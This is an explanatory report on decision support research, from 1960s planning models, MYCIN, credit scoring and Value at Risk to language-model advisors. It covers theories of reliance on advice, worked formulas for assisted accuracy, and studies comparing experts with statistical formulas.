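# What research on decision support systems predicts about AI advisors in high-stakes decisions

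## The tools, and what is meant by speed, confidence, accuracy and accountability

A decision support system is software that informs, calculates, warns, scores or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Managers began to use such systems in the 1960s, and physicians, lenders, planners and bank risk managers have since used many kinds. *A Review On Evaluation And Benefits Of Decision Support Systems* (Pick and Weatherholt, 2013) excludes software that decides without a human decision-maker, however capable it is.

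Large language models, programs trained on very large bodies of text that answer questions in ordinary language, are a new kind of decision support tool. When a person in an organization consults such a model before making a decision, the model serves as an AI advisor. Researchers have studied AI advisors for only a few years and the older tools for more than fifty, but the practical questions have changed little. They are whether people decide faster with the tool, whether they become more confident than the facts warrant, whether they make better decisions, and who is accountable for the bad ones.

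### From the planning model to the language model

In the mid-1960s Michael Scott Morton, then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, built a computerized planning model for a Westinghouse division that made washing machines and dryers. Every month the production manager, the marketing manager and the division president had to agree on a production schedule. The model let them do this at a screen with a keyboard and a light pen. Such a model predicts results from assumptions about sales, costs and stocks. Its users can change an assumption and see the new result before they choose, which is called what-if analysis. In *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers*, Scott Morton called the system experimental and very expensive. He also explained that he had first used the term "management decision systems", but two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had founded a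 company with that name, and "decision support systems" also covered people who were not managers.

The field's best-known framework came soon after, when Gorry and Scott Morton published *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971). They complained that fifteen years of business computing had hardly changed how managers made decisions. They followed Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems, in dividing every decision into intelligence (noticing that there is something to decide), design (working out the possible courses of action) and choice. A decision is structured if rules can handle all three phases. The standard example is reordering a part with steady demand, where a formula sets the quantity and the order goes out when stock falls below a set level. A decision is semi-structured if one or two phases still need judgment, and unstructured if all three do, as with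 a merger or a new product. Gorry and Scott Morton also classified decisions on a second scale, from the control of daily operations to strategic planning, and found that nearly all the computing of their day was used for structured decisions about operations.

Two of their arguments still hold up. One is that most managers needed better methods for using the information they had more than they needed additional information, and a system that only delivered more data could overwhelm them. The other is that the line between structured and unstructured decisions shifts over time. Reordering stock was once the job of a well-paid middle manager whose skill made a visible difference to profits, but by 1971 a formula did better on standard items than most people. Critics objected that such frameworks lacked empirical support. A later laboratory study of MBA students, *An experimental validation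 of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework*, found firm support for the claim that information needs differ across types of system, though the students' ability to tell those needs apart varied with their cognitive style and the mode of presentation.

The founders assumed that, for semi-structured decisions, a person and a machine together do better than either alone, and almost every later study tests this assumption. Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, illustrated it with chess. No program of the time could challenge a good player, but a program could supply openings from a library of great games, search the endgame exhaustively, and in between answer the player's what-if questions about a move. Chess programs have since overtaken every human player, so the example now counts against the assumption and shows that whether a person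 still adds anything depends on how good the tool is.

Planning models reached ordinary offices as spreadsheets. According to Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston devised VisiCalc in 1978, and the program made personal computers worth buying for many firms. A planner who wants to know whether a new plant will pay for itself can change the growth rate in one cell from 3 to 5 percent and see the effect on profit in year five. Gorry and Scott Morton had expected an analyst and a manager to build each model together. With a spreadsheet, the manager could build it alone, without a second person to look it over.

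Decision support developed differently in medicine, where early programs included a system for diagnosing abdominal pain in Leeds and MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on serious infections. *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* describes how MYCIN asked the physician a series of questions, requested laboratory results and gave advice as a specialist would. Some of the pioneers thought that such programs would eventually replace the clinician's judgment. The more modern aim, according to *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*, is for clinician and program to reach a better result together than either could alone, which was also Scott Morton's aim for managers. The 1970s programs were time-consuming, connected poorly with other hospital systems and often stayed within universities.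 *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) adds that people were already asking who would be at fault when a physician followed a program whose reasoning nobody could fully explain.

The clinical alert, a simpler tool based on an if-then rule, spread much further. In an outpatient clinic studied by McDonald (1976), in *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, a computer prompted physicians to check the potassium level of patients taking a diuretic, a drug that can drain the body of potassium. The most common modern alert interrupts a prescriber who selects a drug that could interact with another the patient already takes. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* explains that such an alert describes the interaction and the possible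 harm, and often suggests monitoring, changing the dose or stopping a drug.

Lenders had started before either managers or physicians. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), department stores and finance companies began in the late 1950s to use credit scores, numbers that express the risk that a borrower will not repay. To build a score, a lender collects past loans with known outcomes, including enough defaults to learn from (by a traditional rule of thumb, at least 1,500). A statistical procedure finds which facts about the borrowers predicted default and gives each a weight. The lender then uses the weights to score new applications. Loan officers working by judgment often set requirements and may reject an applicant who fails any one of them, whereas in a score, strength in one respect can offset weakness in another. By the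 end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks and card issuers had scoring systems, and in the 1990s the method reached home mortgages. The Federal Reserve uses the term "credit-scoring system" only for lending in which the model makes the decision mechanically, which falls outside decision support. A loan officer who weighs a score along with other facts is still using decision support.

Banks applied similar statistics to their own portfolios. Value at Risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. If that share is 1 percent, a bank can take the price changes of the last 1,000 trading days, apply each day's changes to today's portfolio, and find the loss that only ten of those days exceed. J.P. Morgan published its version of the technique in 1994, and two years later the Basel Committee of bank supervisors accepted banks' own models for setting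 capital against trading losses. *JP Morgan’s VAR falls to lowest since 2018*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, put the average Value at Risk of the bank's corporate and investment arm at $33 million in the third quarter of 2021, down from $41 million in the quarter before. A risk manager can compare this figure with a limit and tell traders to cut their positions if it is too high. But on days when losses exceed the figure, the bank might lose slightly more than that amount or many times more.

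In *Large language models present new questions for decision support*, Handler, Larsen and Hackathorn (2024) contrast the custom-built tools of earlier research with a general-purpose technology that can help at each of Simon's phases. A loan officer in late 2026 can give a language model a borrower's accounts and the bank's lending policy, ask where the application is weakest, have it recalculate the cash flow at a higher interest rate, dispute the answer, and then request a draft of the memo to the credit committee. The same models can carry out long tasks with little supervision, so an organization must also decide whether a model should advise or act. A review, *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguishes advisory systems, "performative" systems that act, and an intermediate kind that acts unless a person steps in. Only advisory use is decision support in the strict sense,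 and it can easily stop being advisory without anyone noticing. If an officer signs every draft without reading it, for example, the officer is still formally responsible for the decision but no longer makes it.

What each tool leaves to its user differs a good deal.

| What the tool does | Example | What the user receives | What remains for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate | Planning model, spreadsheet, Value at Risk | A number that follows from assumptions and data | Choosing the assumptions; deciding what the number implies |
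| Warn | Clinical alert | A message about one danger, or no message | Judging whether the warning fits the case; catching dangers that no rule covers |
| Score | Credit score | A place on a single scale | Setting the cut-off; looking for facts outside the score |
| Recommend | MYCIN | A proposed diagnosis or action | Accepting or rejecting it |
| Converse | AI advisor | Prose that may contain any of the above | Framing the question; telling a calculation from a guess; checking |

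An AI advisor can do the work of every tool in this table within a few minutes. This is the main reason to expect each set of older studies to apply to only part of what it does, with studies of alerts applying when it warns and studies of spreadsheets applying when it calculates. The freedom to argue with the tool in ordinary language has no real precedent. MYCIN held a kind of dialogue with its users, but the program determined the questions.

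### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Speed is the time a person takes per decision, or the number of decisions completed in a given period. One can improve without the other. The Federal Reserve points out that scoring a few million applications costs a lender little more than scoring a few hundred. A bank may therefore handle far more loans while its officers spend as long as ever on the difficult ones. Decision time should also include the time spent entering data, reading the output and checking it. Practice may shorten these steps, so a single session can mislead. *Decision Support System Effectiveness* (Sharda, Barr and McDonnell, 1988) reports an experiment that ran for eight weeks to allow comparison over time. Three-person student teams managed simulated companies, some with a decision support system and some without, and the researchers recorded decision time, decision quality,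 the number of alternatives considered and the teams' confidence.

Confidence is easy to record, but a team that reports feeling surer may or may not have good grounds for it. Researchers can judge confidence by its calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a planner makes 100 forecasts, gives each a 90 percent chance of being right, and 90 come true, the planner is well calibrated. If only 70 come true, the planner is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A researcher can also ask for ranges, such as the lowest and highest sales the planner thinks likely at 90 percent confidence, and count how often the true figure falls inside. Ratings from "not at all sure" to "very sure" can't be checked this way because "very sure" doesn't correspond to a particular success rate. Tools can also be checked for calibration. Losses should exceed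 a 1 percent Value at Risk figure on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, so a bank that counts ten such days has reason to doubt its model. An AI advisor's stated certainty can be tested in the same way, but it gives little information about the user's calibration, which has to be measured separately.

Accuracy can be measured by process, meaning whether the person took the recommended step, or by outcome, meaning whether the result for the patient or the firm improved. In the case of McDonald's reminders, the number of physicians who ordered the potassium test is a process measure, and the number of patients harmed by low potassium would be an outcome measure. Researchers often prefer process measures because every visit supplies an observation, whereas harm is rare and has many causes. But process measures assume that the recommended step does good, so people who always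 follow an alert score perfectly even if the rule behind it is out of date.

Outcomes can be even harder to judge in business. Pick and Weatherholt note that the accuracy of a decision is generally difficult to establish for semi-structured and unstructured problems. There is no known correct answer to check an acquisition against, and a sound plan may fail in a recession. Even in lending, a bank finds out which borrowers defaulted but never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. A study that reports fewer defaults after a bank adopted a tool must therefore show that the bank did not simply reject more applicants.

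Accountability has no natural unit. It concerns who must explain a decision, who can check it and who bears the loss, and these may be different people. When a bank refuses a loan, an officer may have to give the applicant a reason, an internal auditor may recompute the score, and the shareholders lose money if the bank's policy is bad. Researchers study accountability through the reasons users record for an override (a decision to go against the tool), the files an auditor can reconstruct, the rulings of courts and supervisors, and the verdicts of mock jurors. An auditor can check a credit score because the same inputs and weights always give the same number. An AI advisor may word its answer differently on a second try, and the reasons it offers may not describe the computation that produced the answer. An auditor can learn from a saved transcript what the user read, but not why the user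 agreed.

### Person alone, tool alone, person with tool

Studies of accuracy can compare a person alone, a tool alone and a person with the tool, but few compare all three. Which of these a study compares can reverse its conclusion. In an invented example, a physician and a program each judge the same 100 patients. The physician is right about 80 and the program about 88. Both are right about 74, only the physician is right about 6, only the program is right about 14, and both are wrong about 6. Suppose the physician instead sees the program's answer before deciding, and follows it half the time when only one of them is right. The physician then corrects 7 of the 14 errors that the program would have avoided, but makes 3 new errors among the 6 patients whom only the physician would have judged correctly. The physician with the program is therefore right about 80 + 7 − 3 = 84 patients, which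 is better than the physician alone but worse than the program alone.

With the program's help, the physician is right about four more patients in a hundred than when working alone, but four fewer than the program alone. A study could therefore correctly report a gain or a loss, depending on which comparison it makes. The physician rejected right advice on 7 patients, which is underreliance, and adopted wrong advice on 3, which is overreliance. A physician who always knew which answer to trust would have been right about 94.

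In general, let *T* be the number of cases that only the tool gets right and *P* the number that only the person gets right. Let *a* be the share of the *T* cases in which the person adopts the tool's right answer, and *b* the share of the *P* cases in which the person adopts its wrong one. If the other cases stay as they were, the assisted person does better than the person alone when *aT* is greater than *bP*, and better than the tool alone when (1 − *b*)*P* is greater than (1 − *a*)*T*. Scott Morton's founding assumption was, in effect, that both conditions hold. The first is fairly easy to meet with a good tool. The second becomes harder to meet as the tool improves, because *P* shrinks, leaving fewer cases in which the person can make up for rejecting the tool's right answers.

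Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A hospital that must by law keep a physician in charge needs to know how physicians perform with and without the program, and the program's score on its own is of little use. A lender free to automate small loans also needs the program's own score, since a loan officer who lowers accuracy and adds a salary is hard to justify on accuracy or cost, although the lender may want the officer there to explain refusals. Pick and Weatherholt make a related distinction between testing a system, which shows whether it is technically sound, and testing its implementation, which shows whether it is useful to the people who have it. People have often accepted good results on the first kind of test in place of the second.

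"Alone" also needs a definition. A physician in a control group usually has reference books, colleagues and the hospital's existing alerts, and a planner has a spreadsheet, so studies nearly always compare a new tool with older ones. The problem is worse with AI advisors, because an employee assigned to work without one may have another open on their phone.

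## Theories of how advice changes a decision

Whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone, as the founders assumed, depends on what people do with the machine's output. Four theories of how people use that output start, respectively, from the effort of deciding, the user's expertise, the relation between a subordinate and a supervisor, and the weight people give to advice when they already have an opinion.

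### Effort and accuracy

Suppose someone has to choose among ten apartments that differ in six features. The thorough method, called a weighted additive strategy, is to rate every apartment on every feature, multiply each rating by the feature's importance, and add up the results. A quicker method, called elimination by aspects, is to discard every apartment above a rent limit, then every one too far from work, and so on until one is left. This method can eliminate the best apartment because its rent is slightly over the limit.

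The psychologists Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued that people choose a strategy by trading off accuracy against effort. *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1989) measured effort by counting elementary mental steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding them. For the ten apartments, the additive strategy takes 60 readings, 60 multiplications, 50 additions and nine comparisons. Elimination takes fewer than 20 readings and the same number of comparisons if each test removes at least half of the remaining apartments.

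Designers of decision support systems expected users to analyze problems in more depth because a computer could do the arithmetic. Todd and Benbasat (1991) tested this expectation in three experiments, reported in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids*. Todd's doctoral thesis (1988) describes each experiment. Participants thought aloud as they chose so that the researchers could identify their strategies.

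In the first experiment, people chose among five or ten alternatives, with or without a decision aid. The aid changed their strategies, but they did not process significantly more information. The second experiment used ten or twenty alternatives and produced a stronger effect. Nearly everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, while those without it set a minimum for every feature and rejected any alternative that missed one. Both methods are shortcuts, and perhaps people used them because the aid gave too little help with anything more thorough. So for the third experiment, Todd made an additive strategy easier with the aid and elimination harder. Participants shifted toward whatever the new aid made easy, and some took up the additive strategy once it took little enough effort.

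In *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, Todd and Benbasat (1992) reported two experiments in which people with a decision aid used it to save effort and considered no more information than people without one. They eventually concluded that an aid improves decisions if it makes the more accurate strategy at least as easy as the simpler one.

Critics accepted that effort matters but doubted that it matters so much. In *Perceived Effort Saved's Influence on Perceptions of Effort and Accuracy*, Taylor points out that Todd and Benbasat told participants to choose an apartment as if for themselves, then judged quality by how closely the choice matched the weighted additive answer. Someone who would never live on the ground floor has a reason other than saving effort to rule out every ground-floor apartment. Chu and Spires (2000), in *The Joint Effects of Effort and Quality on Decision Strategy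 Choice*, argued that people weigh quality against effort throughout, so saving effort is not enough to change a strategy. In other experiments that Taylor reviews, people spent more time on a task to maintain their accuracy when the information was awkwardly formatted. These objections weaken the claim that people minimize effort regardless of quality, but they don't undermine Todd's third experiment, in which the design of the aid did change what people did.

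With an AI advisor, the thorough strategy takes almost no effort, since the advisor can compare ten apartments on six features in seconds. But accepting the result unchecked is just as easy, so the only effort left is checking. The theory predicts that users will check an answer when checking is quick, for example when a figure links to the right line of the accounts, and will otherwise tend to accept it unchecked. Taylor's own experiment suggests a further danger, that people may think a tool is accurate partly because it saves them work. Seventy-two business students used the same tool but saw messages implying that it had saved them different amounts of effort. The students' sense of saved effort explained about 15 percent of the variation in how accurate they thought the tool was.

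### Technology dominance

In the 1980s the large accounting firms promoted expert systems, programs that contain the knowledge of experienced practitioners, as a way to save labor and spread expertise. About a decade later they had almost entirely abandoned them. Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates and expands the theory.

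The original theory has eight propositions. Four are about when people rely on a system. Up to a moderate level of experience, people rely on it less as they learn more. Experienced people rely on it when the task is complex, when they know the system well, and when it works through a problem roughly as they would. Two propositions are about the quality of the decision. A beginner who uses an expert's system is more likely to make a bad decision, because they may enter the wrong facts and cannot tell when its answer is unreasonable. A user whose expertise matches the system's can treat it as an "electronic colleague" and decides better with it. According to the last two, long-term use erodes individuals' skills and slows the growth of knowledge in the whole profession.

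There is fairly good evidence that decision support systems can harm beginners' judgment. Sutton and colleagues describe a study of insolvency professionals in which a system made novices' judgments more biased and experts' judgments less biased. In another study, novices assessed a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent error and fraud. Those whose system took them through a fixed list missed more of the weaknesses not on the list than those who had to explore for themselves.

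The evidence for the claim about experts is weaker. Sutton and colleagues concede that recent results are more questionable, and attribute this to systems that did not really collaborate with their users. They may be right, but this explanation makes the claim hard to refute, because any system that fails to help experts can be called insufficiently collaborative. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, reads the research on aided decisions differently. Less knowledgeable users with decision support can do worse than full automation, as Arnold and Sutton would expect, but experts gain little from the support because an expert who is already right in most cases has few errors for a tool to correct.

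As an example of long-term effects, Sutton and colleagues cite a finance department whose staff could no longer do their tax planning after the firm withdrew the system that had done it for them. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) warns that workers and managers may not notice such a loss. The enlarged theory also predicts that novices who work with a system misjudge how much they know. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports research consistent with this prediction. People who used ChatGPT on logical reasoning tests scored higher than people working alone but consistently overestimated their scores.

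Firms built each of the older expert systems for one field and gave it to people who worked in that field. People can ask an AI advisor about many fields, so their expertise varies from question to question. A lender who knows farming well may ask about a loan to a dairy and then a loan to a shipping company, and the model will answer both with equal fluency. Under the theory, this lender would count as an expert in the first case and a beginner in the second.

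### Agency

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The two may want different things, and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. For example, a loan officer who has visited a bakery knows whether the ovens are old and how the owner treats suppliers. Much of this is soft information, which is hard for others to verify. When the officer recommends the loan, the bank's credit committee has trouble telling whether the recommendation reflects careful work, a guess, or a favor to a friend.

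A credit score lets a committee check an officer's judgment, even if the score contains nothing the officer did not already know. Suppose an officer submits 100 recommendations and the committee has time to reopen 20. With scores, the committee can reopen the 20 files on which the officer and the score disagree most. Without them, it would have to choose at random and would reopen only about four of those files on average. Officers who expect questions have a reason to investigate more thoroughly. The theory therefore predicts that scores will improve officers' work even if they give officers no new information. A randomized trial with a bank's credit committees later tested this prediction.

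The same pressure can also make decisions worse. A loan officer who follows the score does not have to explain the decision, but one who overrides it and turns out to be wrong is blamed. If the reasons for an override are hard to write down, the officer is safer following the score even when it is mistaken. The effect depends largely on whether the committee gives credit for well-argued overrides or only punishes failed ones.

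A score works as a check on a loan officer because the officer does not control it. An officer who consults a language model decides what to tell it, and can rephrase the question until the answer favors the loan. The committee has a comparable check only if it runs the model itself on the same file, or at least sees every question the officer asked.

### Weighing advice against a first estimate

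Psychologists study advice with an arrangement they call the judge-advisor system. The judge, who makes the decision, gives a first estimate, receives the advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice measures how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A planner who expects to sell 1,000 units, sees a forecast of 1,400 and settles on 1,100 has moved 100 of the 400 units toward the forecast, giving the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if the planner ignores the forecast and 1 if the planner adopts it. If planner and tool are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5. If the tool's typical error is half the planner's, the best weight rises to 0.8.

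Theories usually predict that decision makers give too much weight to their own estimate, because they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. Their opinion of the advisor also matters. *Advice from artificial intelligence* found that people are readier to ask advisors they consider competent and trustworthy, whether human or machine, and that the task affects this judgment. In one experiment, participants preferred advice from a person when identifying the emotion in a photographed face and from a machine when working out a sum.

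Advice can't move a person part of the way on a yes-or-no decision, so researchers count cases instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists, among other measures, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, which are easy to confuse. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the tool's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the tool's answer. A physician who would have made the same diagnosis anyway raises the agreement fraction without relying on the tool. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases in which the person and the AI disagree.

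People mostly keep their first answer when an AI contradicts it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets covering over 41,000 human decisions on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When it contradicted people, they adopted its answer in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. They were therefore slightly better than chance at recognizing good advice.

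Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. The second person would have sided with the AI in 71 percent of the cases in which it was right, about twice the rate at which people had changed their own minds, but would have rejected only 47 percent of the wrong answers. Because right answers were much more common, this procedure would have been on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, though it would have needed a second person in a fifth to a half of cases.

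Someone who asks an AI advisor before forming an opinion has no first estimate to defend. The judge-advisor model then predicts little about the decision, and the effort theory would predict that the person adopts too much of the advice rather than too little. Organizations can influence which mistake is more likely by deciding whether employees must record their own view before they consult the AI.

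### The arithmetic of reliance

All four theories are about how often people adopt right and wrong advice, and a short formula connects those two rates to the accuracy of the decision. Let *t* be the tool's accuracy, *a* the share of its right advice that the user adopts, and *b* the share of its wrong advice that the user adopts. When users do not adopt the advice, they decide by their own judgment, which may happen to agree with it. Let *h* be the user's own accuracy on the cases the tool gets right and *k* the user's own accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. Then

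assisted accuracy = *t*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*] + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)*k*

Suppose a tool is right in 85 percent of 1,000 cases (*t* = 0.85) and the user adopts 90 percent of its right answers (*a* = 0.9). Working alone, the user gets 72 percent of the 850 cases the tool gets right (*h* = 0.72) and 60 percent of the 150 it gets wrong (*k* = 0.60), for a total of 702 correct decisions, or 70.2 percent. With the tool, the user adopts 765 of the 850 right answers and judges the other 85 cases unaided, getting about 61 of them right, for a total of about 826. The user and tool together beat the tool alone only if the user also gets more than about 24 of the remaining 150 cases right.

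| Share of wrong advice adopted (*b*) | Wrong answers adopted | Errors of the tool that the user corrects | Accuracy of the pair | Accuracy of the tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90 | 36 | 86.2% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 135 | 9 | 83.5% | 85% |

The break-even point is at a *b* of about 0.74. In both rows the user does far better than alone. Acceptance rates would not show which pair beats the tool. The user accepts 85.5 percent of all advice in the first row and 90 percent in the second, and a manager might well think the higher rate is better. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right in two out of three cases and people follow it in two out of three, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent, depending on which cases they override.

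When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula reduces to a weighted average of the tool's accuracy and the user's, so the pair cannot beat the better of the two. The pair can do so only if the user adopts right advice sufficiently more often than wrong advice. This may be why Meyer finds fairly consistently in the literature that a person with an aid does no better than the better of the two alone. Efforts to increase trust in a tool can easily raise *a* and *b* together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more, although the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not its sources agreed.

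If the tool improves to *t* = 0.95 and the user's habits stay as in the first row of the table, the pair reaches 93.5 percent, higher than before but below the tool's 95. To match the tool, the user could now decline at most about one in 22 of its right answers, down from one in ten.

The formula assumes that users are as accurate when they reject advice as they are otherwise, which is often doubtful. People may reject right advice precisely when they hold a firm but mistaken view. If their accuracy in those cases is 40 percent instead of 72, the accuracy of the pair in the first row drops from 86.2 to 83.5 percent, below that of the tool. But people may also reject wrong advice mainly on subjects they know well, in which case the formula underestimates their accuracy.

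Researchers can avoid the assumption by recording the user's first answer. They can then measure *a* only on cases the tool alone got right and *b* only on cases the user alone got right, as in the earlier example of the physician and the 100 patients. The same formula holds as long as users keep their answer when the tool agrees with it. Berger and colleagues use this version and assume for simplicity that *h* equals *k*. Their average rates imply that people with advice were right in roughly 74 percent of cases, compared with about 69 percent for people alone and 77 percent for the AI.

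### A test for transfer

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from tools quite unlike an AI advisor, and whether a finding should carry over depends on its cause. Some findings may result from human limits, such as reluctance to spend effort or to give up a first answer. Those limits remain when the software changes, so these findings should keep their direction, though not necessarily their size. Findings that result from an organization's incentives, such as a committee that asks why people overrode the tool but never why they agreed with it, should hold wherever the same rewards and checks remain. Findings that depend on features of the old tool, such as narrow scope, fixed output and a known error rate, need new studies.

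Todd's third experiment changed the decision aid and kept other factors fixed. People still preferred less effort, but they favored a different strategy. The preference for less effort should therefore carry over to AI advisors, but the popularity of elimination by aspects should not.

Handler and colleagues emphasize the difference in scope. Another difference is that the user of a general-purpose model decides its role. *Who Does What?* (2026) identified 17 ways of dividing work between person and model across 113 papers, and found on real clinical cases that the choice among them can change both the model's output and the decision. An experiment on a model that proposes a diagnosis may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a model that critiques the physician's own diagnosis.

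*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that generative AI accepts and produces a much wider range of material than earlier tools, and that its output is probabilistic. Two officers with the same file may therefore get different advice. An officer may also accept two paragraphs of an answer and reject a third, which makes it hard to say how much of the advice the officer adopted. Studies that count adoptions need a task with a single answer, but much of what people ask an AI advisor doesn't have one.

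The model's error rate is harder to know than a credit score's because its tasks vary so much. A bank can check a credit score by counting how many borrowers in each score band defaulted. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of questions about published accounts and 60 percent of questions about local property, while the officer alone is right on 70 percent of both. If half the questions are of each kind, an officer who adopts all the model's answers will be right 77.5 percent of the time. An officer who adopts its answers about accounts but relies on their own judgment about property will be right 82.5 percent of the time, without having to recognize which individual answers are wrong. But the officer can do this only if someone has measured the model's accuracy separately for each kind of question.

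## Tests of the tools without a user

Researchers usually measure a tool's accuracy without a user. They give the tool past cases with known outcomes and count how often it is right, and they often give experts the same cases for comparison. Such tests are cheap, can cover thousands of cases, and measure *t* in the formula for assisted accuracy. Psychologists were running them before managers had decision support systems.

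### Experts against simple formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies in which trained people and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes. A typical task was to use test scores and college grades to predict how well graduate students would do. The formulas did better. Dawes (1979) reviewed the next 25 years of research in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* and found no study in which experts beat a formula when both worked from the same coded facts. Meehl had counted one such study in 1965, but another psychologist disputed it.

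Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled the studies on human health and behavior. Formulas were on average about 10 percent more accurate than experts, and they were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In more than half of the studies, the experts did about as well as the formula or better. A formula is therefore a safer choice than an expert for this kind of task, though it won't always be more accurate. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is usually cheaper.

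Most of the formulas were linear models, which weight facts and add them up, much as a credit score does. Dawes showed that the choice of weights matters surprisingly little. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies he summarized, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Task | Judges | Formula copying each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
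|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

To copy a judge, researchers find the weights that best reproduce the judge's own predictions and then use the formula in the judge's place. The copies contain no information about the true outcomes, yet on average they beat the judges in every row. The usual explanation is consistency. A person's judgments combine a steady policy with random variation from mood, fatigue or the previous file, and the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. If *r* is the correlation that the policy alone would achieve, and *s* is the share of the variance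 in the judgments that comes from the policy, the judge achieves only

*r* × √*s*

Suppose a loan officer's ratings would correlate 0.50 with repayment if the officer applied their policy consistently, but a third of the variance in the actual ratings is random. The actual ratings will then correlate about 0.41 with repayment. A formula that copies the policy leaves out the random part, so its ratings will correlate 0.50 with repayment.

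Consistency is only part of the explanation, because the random weights did about as well as the copies. Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of weights at random for each task and fixed only their direction, so that higher grades always counted in a student's favor. The judges' contribution was therefore knowing which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, physicians coded features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features did.

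Bankers did no better than psychologists. In a study by Libby that Dawes describes, 43 loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. Using five financial ratios they had requested, they classified an average of 74 percent of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

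Critics replied that better judges or more important outcomes would have given different results. Dawes answered that they had failed to produce an example in 25 years. That is a strong answer about judges, but it doesn't settle whether soft information would help, because the people in these comparisons had only the information the formula had. The studies show that people are poor at combining facts, but not that lenders should do without loan officers.

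A formula with a good record could still go unused. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who did better.

### Accuracy in new settings

Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the table's four rows, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it. In the Illinois data, predictions from the best possible weights correlated 0.69 with the grades used to calculate those weights, but predictions from fitted weights correlated only 0.57 with grades not used in the fitting. Tools can lose much more accuracy than this when conditions change or when another organization adopts them.

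Banks backtest a Value at Risk model by comparing each day's figure with the next day's result. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, did this for six large American banks, using daily records the banks kept for their supervisors, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Losses should exceed a 1 percent figure on 1 percent of days, or about 36 of the 3,640 trading days in the six banks' combined records, but they did so on only 16. At four of the banks, the average figure was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss that was exceeded on 1 percent of days, so by this measure the models were too cautious.

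But 14 of the 16 breaches came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. Losses exceeded the figure on 3.6 percent of the days in those months. One bank's worst loss exceeded its figure by about 15 standard deviations of its daily results. Over the whole period this bank had only three breaches, half the expected number, so a supervisor who counted breaches without considering their size would have called its model cautious.

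The banks' models covered thousands of market prices and rates and tens of thousands of positions. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared them with a simple, standard statistical model that used only each bank's past daily profits and losses and raised its estimate after wide swings. At four of the five banks that had breaches in the crisis, the simple model's figure was 80 to 250 percent higher during those months than in the three months before. Changes in the banks' own figures ranged from a 20 percent fall to a 30 percent rise. On average, the simple model covered the risk about as well as the banks' models did, with lower figures, though some of its breaches also came in clusters.

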